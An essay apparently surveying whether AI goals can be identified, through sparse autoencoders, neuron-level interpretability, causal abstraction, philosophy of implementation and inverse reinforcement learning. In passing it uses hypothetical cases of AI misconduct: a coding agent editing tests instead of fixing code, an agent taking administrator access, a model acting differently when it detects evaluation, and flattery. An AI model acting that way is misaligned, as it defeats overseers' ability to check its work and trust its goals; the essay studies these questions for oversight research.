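With all three changes, the runs on artificial data were almost identical. On Pythia, the design was slightly less consistent than the standard one, although it reconstructed the activations more accurately. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial ones, don't come from a sparse dictionary. The theorem behind the design assumes that the error is low on almost every input, that features occur in varied combinations, and that no two features always occur together. Approval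 and accuracy in the chatbot example come close to violating the last assumption, since accuracy never occurs without approval.

Another approach is to put the features in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs to rebuild activations from the first feature alone, from the first two, from the first three and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. They compared these with Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that ranks features only in groups. On Gemma 2 2B, the fully ordered SAEs were more consistent in how they ordered features, and their leading features matched better across seeds. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and the Matryoshka SAEs were more stable over the whole dictionary of 4,096. The proof that the method recovers the true features in order of frequency assumes that the activations have a sparse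 dictionary that meets the spark condition.

Peng and colleagues are the most optimistic about ordinary SAEs. They theorize that a model's activations are built from a fixed set of atomic features, and that SAEs find the most common ones first. If so, a small SAE's features should reappear in larger ones. In their SAEs for two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger size, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was usually about 1%.

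These figures don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose, because Peng and colleagues compared features by direction alone and looked for matches to each small SAE's features in a much larger dictionary. They also found that common features were the most likely to persist, as their theory predicts. But the 2,900 or so features that persisted would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a model represents food or music, but less so for someone looking for a goal that the model rarely acts on.

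The theory also offers an explanation of compounds like the Einstein feature. An SAE that has too few features, or can activate too few at once, saves space by merging atoms that often occur together. Peng and colleagues call the results molecules and expect them to break up in larger SAEs. They checked this on features for words that begin with particular letters. A typical pair of these features had a similarity of 0.14 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features and 0.01 in the largest dictionary, as expected if they had stopped sharing a common part. But all of this evidence comes from embedding models. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the inner layers of a model that writes text, where researchers hope to find goals.

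### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even if these efforts succeed and every SAE trained on a model returns the same dictionary, that dictionary might not match the features the model uses. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that study a layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe how the activations vary. These may differ from the features of the model, which are the ones its later computations use.

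Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 features shared by two different embedding models, including one for trade tariffs and another for species of milkvetch. This is good evidence that the features are not accidents of one training run. But activations have patterns partly because text does. Writing about tariffs differs from other writing in many ways that would show up in any model's activations, so an SAE could find the same pattern in both models even if neither used it as a unit.

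Agreement between runs can also come from the researchers' training choices. If they train SAEs on the two-neuron chatbot with the bias fixed at zero and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, every run that reaches the optimum will return dictionary C, whatever its seed. The runs will agree because of the penalty, and nothing the next layer does favours C over A. Nelson and colleagues treat stability only as a prerequisite for finding the true features, and features that are the same in every run may still be wrong.

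*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* contains no conclusive argument, which was the reason given in its comments for the "may" in the title. A pattern in the activations will often be one that the model uses, but researchers can only find out by looking at what the model does with it.

### The case for neurons

A language model can also be decomposed into its own neurons, without training a second network to find the parts. Each layer of the model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP expands the incoming activation into a longer list of numbers, applies an activation function to each number separately, and combines the results into an output. Each number in the longer list belongs to one of the block's neurons.

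The neurons' directions have a special status because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive 3 and −3, and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (3, 0). Along dictionary B's directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the same input has coefficients 0 and 4.24. Neither is negative, so applying the function to these coefficients leaves the input at (3, −3). A network that applied the function to coefficients along B's directions would therefore be a different network. Researchers call the neuron basis privileged for this reason. The block's output goes through no such step, so its coordinates have no special status.

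This may explain why neurons once looked worse than they are. Earlier comparisons with SAEs often used the coordinates of the block's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the neurons themselves and needed about a hundredth as many units to explain the same behaviour, which was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top ones, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. With a better way of estimating influence, keeping about 200 neurons preserved the preference almost completely, and replacing only those 200 neurons' activations with their averages almost completely removed it. SAE features did no better. In a second task, the model had to identify a city's state and then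 that state's capital. Small groups of neurons corresponded to steps such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

Neurons also need no reconstruction, so they leave no unexplained error. The old objection to them was that they respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this is mostly untrue of modern models. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its poles. Preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

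Much of this change comes from a different view of what belongs together. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate it would look like a jumble, but its history gives it a single theme. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A Titanic neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, while its weak ones include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Cammarata would prefer not to rely on a single score, but kept this one because early readers wanted a rough number.

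A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and a second model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, a model used the description to estimate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.

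Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, that is, they have several unrelated meanings. One neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Such a neuron need not cause confusion if it has only one of its meanings at a time and the rest of the network can distinguish them.

### How many neurons it takes

The sparsity figure in Tigges and colleagues' study comes from a single model. Later in November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

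In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose sixfold in the Qwen3 family and 1.4-fold in Granite. The original figure of 7.8% for Goodfire's model also left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

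None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately. Every one of the 286,000 neurons might have a clear description, but the reply shows that an explanation made of clearly described neurons can still be far too long for anyone to read. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they asked about a single choice between two verb forms, whereas the loss depends on everything the model predicts. The number of neurons involved in a question about goals would depend on whether the question is more like choosing a verb form or more like predicting text in general. A goal that affects a model's conduct across many tasks seems more like predicting text in general.

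### Is a readable basis the right one for goals?

The case for treating neurons as parts of the network is stronger than the case for SAE features. It is based on how the network computes, so it would hold even if nobody could interpret any of the neurons. In the chatbot example, it favours dictionary A, whose features are the two neurons. The developer who wants to know what happens without approval could then set the first neuron to zero and get a definite answer.

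However, the answer is only as good as the label, because somebody still has to say what a neuron's job is even though its direction is fixed. Cammarata's thresholds are relevant again here. Suppose a neuron is active when a model agrees with a user, whether the user is right or wrong. One researcher might say that its single job is agreeing, while another might say that it has two jobs, confirming facts and flattering people. Both could predict its activations equally well but disagree about whether the model has a motive to flatter. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, noting that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They try to avoid it by studying how other parts of the network use each neuron, which might distinguish the two descriptions if later layers treat the two kinds of agreement differently.

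The argument from the activation function also covers only part of the model. Between blocks, a language model carries information in the residual stream, a running total to which each block adds its output. No activation function acts on each coordinate of that total separately, as one does on each neuron, so the argument doesn't pick out a set of directions there. If a model stores information about its goal over a long task, some of that information presumably passes through the residual stream, where the choice of dictionary is still open.

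And a goal probably involves more than one neuron, so researchers who agree about every neuron might still group them differently. One might find a mechanism for pleasing users where another finds a faulty mechanism for being accurate. Good labels for the neurons would narrow the disagreement, because each side would have to account for the same parts, but they wouldn't necessarily end it.

The studies above all measure disagreement about a model's parts. None of them has two groups infer one model's goals from different decompositions and compare their answers. The percentages in these studies don't show whether two decompositions would lead to the same conclusion about goals. Two SAEs that share 30% of their features might do so, if the relevant features are in that 30% or if each SAE captures the same information in its own way. Two that share every feature can still lead to opposite conclusions,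 as A and C do.

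## Do interventions on the network pick out one algorithm?

Researchers who disagree about a network's parts might still agree about which algorithm it runs, meaning a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. The chatbot in the earlier example might work out whether a statement is accurate and whether the user would approve, then combine the answers, whichever neurons or features carry out each step. If experiments could show which algorithm a network runs, the choice of dictionary for describing its activations would matter less. The most direct experiments change a network's internal states mid-run and compare the result with an algorithm's prediction.

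### Swapping states between runs

Suppose a network should compute exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it computes two variables, "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false.

The network has two hidden neurons. The first adds the inputs, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. The second outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The final layer subtracts twice the second neuron's output from the first neuron's, and any result above 0.5 counts as a 1. To compare the network with the algorithm, we need a mapping from network states to algorithm states. Here, "at least one" is true when the first neuron outputs 1 or more, and "both" is true when the second neuron outputs 1.

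An interchange intervention tests the mapping like this:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as (1, 1), and record the state of the "both" neuron, which is 1.
2. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 0). The neurons output 1 and 0.
3. Before the final layer runs, replace the "both" neuron's 0 with the recorded 1. The final layer computes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as a 0.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. "At least one" is true and "both" is now true as well, so the algorithm also outputs 0.

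Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. The four possible inputs make 16 pairs for each variable, and this network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when every permitted change to the algorithm's variables matches a change to the network's states in this way.

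With deletion, the chatbot's dictionaries disagreed about which activation counted as the same situation without approval. Swapping avoids this problem because it uses only values that the network reaches in some run. But the user approved of every statement in the chatbot's data, so no run can supply a state without approval.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

A perfect score would identify the network's algorithm if only one algorithm, with one mapping, could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, including one that had learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

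The researchers first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that might represent the algorithms' variables. After they discarded redundant variants, 159 mappings between an algorithm and the network had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

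These totals include very different kinds of disagreement. For a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Half of them treat one neuron as computing "not both" and another as computing "neither", and the other half reverse the two labels. This can happen when a neuron has three levels of activity, like the adding neuron above. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, that neuron detects "at least one", and with a cut-off between 1 and 2, it detects "both". Cammarata had the same problem with thresholds for a neuron's job.

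Many of the other differences are less serious. The 24 interpretations use only six sets of cut-offs. Interpretations that share a set differ only about what a neuron would do with combinations that never occur on ordinary inputs, such as "neither" and "both" at once. An interchange intervention can create that combination, and the result would rule out some of the interpretations. In the same network, four of the 56 formulas for XOR had perfect mappings. Two of these, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", can place the same distinctions in the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, so they seem to differ only in naming. The totals therefore overstate the number of real rivals, although the choice of cut-offs still leaves several.

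The totals grow quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. The search skipped circuits containing 70% or more of a network's components, so the true numbers of interpretations are higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

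However, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations each. The number fell as the tasks increased from one to four, with no clear trend after that. Perhaps a network that learns more tasks has less room for duplicate pathways. Language models are far wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks, and the experiments don't show which difference would matter more.

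The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Méloux and colleagues could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. But the layers they searched had only three neurons each. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

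### Two pathways to the same output

The 85 circuits are not necessarily rival accounts of what the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with a simple system. An input X is either 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1.

The candidate explanations are four circuits, which contain only A, only B, both nodes, or neither. Each circuit fixes the nodes it leaves out at 0. Researchers who only watch the system run can reject the empty circuit, which fails whenever X is 1. The other three all correctly predict that Y equals X. A preference for small circuits rules out the circuit with both nodes but leaves A alone tied with B alone. Swapping A and B doesn't change the system, so no rule that treats the nodes alike can break the tie.

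Setting the nodes by hand gives more information. This table lists the output of the system and of each candidate.

| Intervention | Real system | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

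Setting A to 0 eliminates the A-only circuit, because the network's output still follows X through B, but it doesn't eliminate the B-only circuit. Setting A to 1 eliminates the B-only circuit, because the output is then 1 even when X is 0. These two interventions leave only the circuit with both nodes. Setting both nodes to the same value doesn't distinguish between any of the three circuits. A researcher who deleted one node at a time would see no change in the output and might wrongly conclude that neither node matters.

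In this case the disagreement had an answer. The system has both pathways, A and B, and either alone is enough. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may be related in the same way. The preference for small circuits favoured the two incomplete candidates.

Further interventions can rule out candidate algorithms but never restore one. It is hard to know which interventions to try, because a large network may have a backup pathway that works only in certain contexts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In their view, experiments can only narrow the explanations down to those that the available interventions cannot tell apart. If changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, researchers have shown that the change works under the conditions they tested,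 but not yet that they have found *the* mechanism for refusal.

### Mappings that can match anything

More interventions might not pick out one algorithm if researchers can also adjust the mapping to fit each result. In the XOR experiments, each variable had to be stored in particular neurons. Real networks may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often convert a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. This conversion is usually a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

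In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without any limit on the transformation, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
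- The network has enough neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Each input has its own activation, so the input can be recovered from the activation. The transformation can identify the input, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and write each value into its own coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates may hold a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. The transformation can map this combination to any unused activation that the later layers turn into the output the algorithm gives for those values. The transformation therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce an answer at the end.

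Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real networks, though the one about outputs can fail in some. They prove that randomly initialised transformers, the usual kind of language model, almost certainly keep different inputs distinct, but only if activations have unlimited precision, which computers can't store.

They also trained such mappings on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In the test sentences, two people such as Juana and Kristi find something, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should name Juana. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear mapping, the match was perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task, and after training they matched the algorithm less well than they had with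 random weights.

Training did allow a simpler mapping to work. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A transformation with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly before, during and after that point. Transformations with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training, and a linear one came close only in the fully trained model. This is some evidence that training produced a structure like the algorithm's, and that the eight-layer transformation was too powerful to reveal the change.

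The powerful mappings gave a poor match when the test sentences contained names that weren't in their training data. On a different task, comparing pairs of items, one algorithm stayed at around 50% IIA with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their transformation was too small for that algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping will work on new inputs.

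### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had already argued about a similar problem. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it.

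A rock can be described as running a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock's surroundings constantly affect it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can therefore divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven stages and define A as any of the rock's physical states during stages one, three, five and seven, and B as any of those during stages two, four and six. Under these definitions, the rock goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any machine that takes no input, so if having a mind were just a matter of running the right program, the rock would have one.

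Putnam made a weaker claim about machines with inputs and outputs. He argued that any system with the right input–output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, functionalism is no different from a theory that looks only at behaviour.

Chalmers replies that to implement the machine, the rock must match all of the machine's possible transitions, and Putnam's construction matches only one run. Under a rule that A leads to B, the rock must move to B however it came to be in A, but in slightly different weather it might have done something else. The machine may also have rules for states it never enters during those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

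In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends the weaker claim that every open physical system, over a limited period, goes through the states of an automaton's run. Chalmers could accept much of this, since he and Bishop disagree about whether the transitions not used in that run matter. Those transitions matter to the developer of a coding agent, who wants to know how the agent will behave on jobs it hasn't done yet.

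Chalmers found a version of Putnam's trick that works even against tests of what would happen, such as interchange interventions. Suppose a system keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever it is set. The system then satisfies the required conditionals for every automaton with the same input–output behaviour. For example, a device that always outputs zero, if given an input memory and a dial, counts as implementing a device that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on much the same thing, because a layer that gives every input its own activation is an input memory.

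Chalmers's solution is to consider automata whose states have many parts, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and be able to vary independently. Some false implementations remain possible, but they have to grow enormously. One with three parts triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. This argument doesn't carry over directly to Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because a neuron with unlimited precision could store an ever-longer record without getting bigger.

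Requiring variables to occupy separate regions excludes their transformations, which can compute each variable from a whole layer. But it also excludes any variable that a network really spreads over neurons it uses for other things. Chalmers thought the requirement might be too strict even for ordinary computers, which can move a variable from one part of memory to another.

Intervening on the network does not guarantee a single answer. The philosopher Shagrir argues that theories of implementation like Chalmers's allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at the same time. Chalmers agrees that this can happen, for example when a computer runs two programs. Both descriptions are then true, which becomes a problem when they suggest different goals for the system.

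### Does a simple mapping settle the matter?

One remedy is to accept only simple mappings, such as linear ones. This excludes the lookup table in the theorem, and in the Pythia experiments linear mappings followed the model's real ability much more closely than powerful ones did. But the remedy restores a fact about which algorithm a network runs only if it rules out all but one algorithm and there is some reason to think that the simplest mapping is the right one.

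Preferring simpler explanations often leaves more than one candidate algorithm. The 159 mappings for the XOR network were already of the simplest kind, with each variable located in particular neurons. Méloux and colleagues also tried choosing the sparsest explanation, but this didn't single one out. They ask whether one should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

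Requiring the mapping to be linear also doesn't settle the choice between dictionaries A and B for the chatbot. One candidate algorithm has a single variable, whether the statement is accurate, and gives a score of 4 if it is and 2 if it isn't. With dictionary A, the variable is the second neuron. Swapping its value from a welcome falsehood into a welcome truth changes the activation from (2, 2) to (2, 0), which scores 2. With dictionary B, the variable is the coefficient of b₁, and the same swap gives (1, 1), which also scores 2. Swaps in the opposite direction give (2, 2) and (3, 1) respectively, which both score 4. Both mappings are linear and have perfect IIA, but only A has a separate approval feature.

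Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure simplicity by description length. They add the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it, and prefer the shortest explanation that is accurate enough. But they acknowledge that the length of an explanation in human terms depends on the interpreter's goals and prior knowledge, so they propose measuring it on the model's own structure instead. Chalmers had a related worry about dismissing the states of Putnam's rock as unnatural. He saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could justify this, and thought there would have to be one if having a mind is an objective matter. There would also have to be one if having a goal is an objective matter.

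Sutter and colleagues favour linear mappings in the Pythia case but say they can't formally justify the preference. Some evidence counts against always preferring linear mappings, such as signs that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They advise using linear mappings when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear.

One such reason could come from how the network computes. A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the current activation, so it can read a linear variable in one step. If extracting a variable takes more computation than the remaining layers can perform, the network can't be using that variable in the form the mapping gives it. Researchers could therefore limit a mapping to operations that the rest of the network can perform. This limit would permit some non-linear mappings, and it would be based on the network rather than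 on a general preference for simplicity.

Comparison with random networks could provide another reason. In an experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, simple probes could tell positive from negative film reviews using any layer of the language model BERT. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of the model with random weights. If a type of mapping matches an algorithm just as well in random networks, a perfect score doesn't show that the network learned the algorithm. A mapping that also works on new inputs, such as names that weren't used to fit it, is more convincing.

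Researchers can also test a restriction on networks whose algorithms they already know. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks by hand to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four designs sorted the numbers and two counted them, and each design had 100 variants. They then measured whether linear transformations could turn one network's activations into another's, and scored pairs of designs from 0 to 1 on how hard they were to tell apart. The sorting designs scored 0.43 on average among themselves and 0.01 against the counting designs. The linear comparison therefore distinguished networks that used different methods but gave nearly the same answers. However, it did not identify either method, and trained networks may be less tidy than hand-built ones.

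These reasons for treating a simple mapping as evidence of which algorithm a network runs all assume that there is a fact about which one it runs. Alternatively, one could say that running an algorithm just *is* having a suitably simple mapping to it. A tie between equally simple mappings would then mean that there is no single answer. Dictionaries A and B may be such a tie. We can compute the chatbot's score for every possible pair of activations of its two neurons, so no further intervention on that layer could favour one dictionary over the other. Any fact that decides between them would have to lie elsewhere, for example in how earlier layers produce the two activations or in what those activations track outside the network.

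## Does behaviour settle what a system is trying to do?

A developer who can't tell whether dictionary A or dictionary B is right could watch what the system does instead of looking inside the network. We routinely do this with people, and don't need a brain scan to tell that someone sprinting along a platform wants to catch the train. If behaviour were enough to determine a system's goals, we could know those goals without agreeing on how to decompose the network.

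### Inferring a reward from conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical version of this idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each step a system might take, and an algorithm searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to work out which reward function would explain a given policy. Ng and Russell published algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested that researchers might use them to find out what a natural system is optimising.

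Many reward functions explain any given policy. Suppose a system in state s takes action a, arrives in state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. If every step earns zero, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal. The same is true if every step earns some other constant reward, provided the system can't change how many steps it gets. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged.

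Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with zero for states that end the task, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The system gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole run, these gains and losses cancel except for the value of Φ at the starting state, which no action can affect.

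For example, suppose an agent gets administrator access to a server and uses it to finish a job. One reward function gives 1 point for finishing. Let Φ be 0.5 while the agent has access and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 1. The new function gives 0.5 for getting access and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for finishing, and it subtracts 0.5 if the agent loses access or gives up. Under the first function, the agent seems to value access only as a means. Under the second, it seems to value access partly for its own sake. But every way of finishing the job still earns 1 point in total, so the agent makes the same choices under both.

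Even unlimited data wouldn't remove these ambiguities, because perfect information about optimal behaviour still leaves the reward unidentified, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If how often it picks the better action depends on how much better that action is, its mistakes show how strongly it prefers one option to another. Such an agent's behaviour in a known environment determines its reward except for a potential function, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the reward can also take any value in situations that never arise. The observer also has to know how error-prone the agent is, because a careless agent with strong preferences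 can act exactly like a careful one with weak preferences.

### When does the ambiguity matter?

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the order in which a dictionary's features are listed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in that use. For example, someone building a second agent to act optimally in the same environment can ignore both rescaling and shaping.

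Other uses need more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes, with C best and A worst, and never makes a mistake. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 for A, B and C fit this ranking, and so do 0, 9 and 10. An agent choosing between B for certain and an even chance of A or C should gamble under the first set of scores, because the gamble averages 5 and B scores 1. Under the second set, it should take B, which scores 9 while the gamble still averages 5. A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about the scores, if mistakes are more common when two outcomes are close in value.

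Behaviour is the poorest guide to a system's goals when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Only the average reward affects whether the agent takes it, so rewards of 1 and 1 explain its behaviour as well as −10 and 12 do. If the action always leads to the first outcome in a new environment, its reward is 1 under the first reward function and −10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data, the learnt reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome and not just on the action. A developer who tests an agent in a sandbox and then releases it onto real servers may face this problem.

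This last problem is a case of underdetermination, since the developer could learn more by watching the agent in several environments, provided it follows the same policy in all of them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model acts differently when it detects an evaluation, a finite set of tests may not identify its objective, even where inverse reinforcement learning would normally succeed.

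### Planners and rewards

The methods so far assume that the system is rational or departs from rationality in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper is about how an AI could infer what people want, but its mathematics applies to any system with a policy.

They describe an agent as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Suppose a coding agent always edits the tests instead of fixing the code. At least three pairs fit:

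| Planner | Reward for fixing the code | Reward for editing the tests | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Edits the tests |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Edits the tests |
| Edits the tests whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | Edits the tests |

The agent in the top row wants to edit the tests and does so. The one in the middle row hates editing tests and always does what it hates most. The one in the bottom row wants nothing and is built to edit tests. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. This holds even for an observer who knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly. Watching the agent in more environments may not help either, since reversing both the planner and the sign of every reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged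 in every environment.

The middle row may not really conflict with the top one. An engineer can write the same program to maximise a score or to minimise a penalty, and nobody concludes that the second version is averse to the result. For a simple program, the two rows could be two ways of stating the same fact. But the reward's sign matters a great deal to anyone who acts on the reward. An assistant trying to give this agent what it wants would help it edit tests if it used the top row, and stop it if it used the middle one.

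Partly rational planners give more plausible rival explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose the agent fixes the code on short jobs and edits the tests on long ones. It may want passing tests and get them in whichever way is easier. Or it may want working code but resort to shortcuts when a job takes too long, much as people who want to be fit skip the gym. A developer would see the agent's goal as the problem in the first case and its lack of persistence as the problem in the second.

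### Can simplicity choose the right pair?

When many theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and reason as follows:

1. Given a program for a pair, one more short instruction (apply the planner to the reward) yields the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
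2. Given a program for the policy, a few more instructions yield a degenerate pair, such as the planner that ignores rewards, together with a reward of zero. So degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing both signs also takes only a few instructions. So every sensible pair has a mirror image that is about equally simple.
4. A sensible account of a person's goals and biases is probably much more complex than the degenerate pairs. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the degenerate ones.

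The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Even then, the last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong each such bias is and also what counts as a bias, which people disagree about, sometimes even with themselves.

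This step is less convincing for some AI systems. The shortest program for a chess engine's moves probably contains a search procedure and a way of scoring positions, because a table of all its moves would be astronomically long. These two parts look like a planner and a goal, but the "no goal" pair can use the same program to generate the moves, then treat them as a fixed policy with no reward behind it. Anyone who objects that the program does contain a goal has to look at how it computes the moves, which brings back the disagreements about internal parts.

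Small differences in length don't settle the question either. A few bits matter if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, but the choice of programming language can change which pair is shorter.

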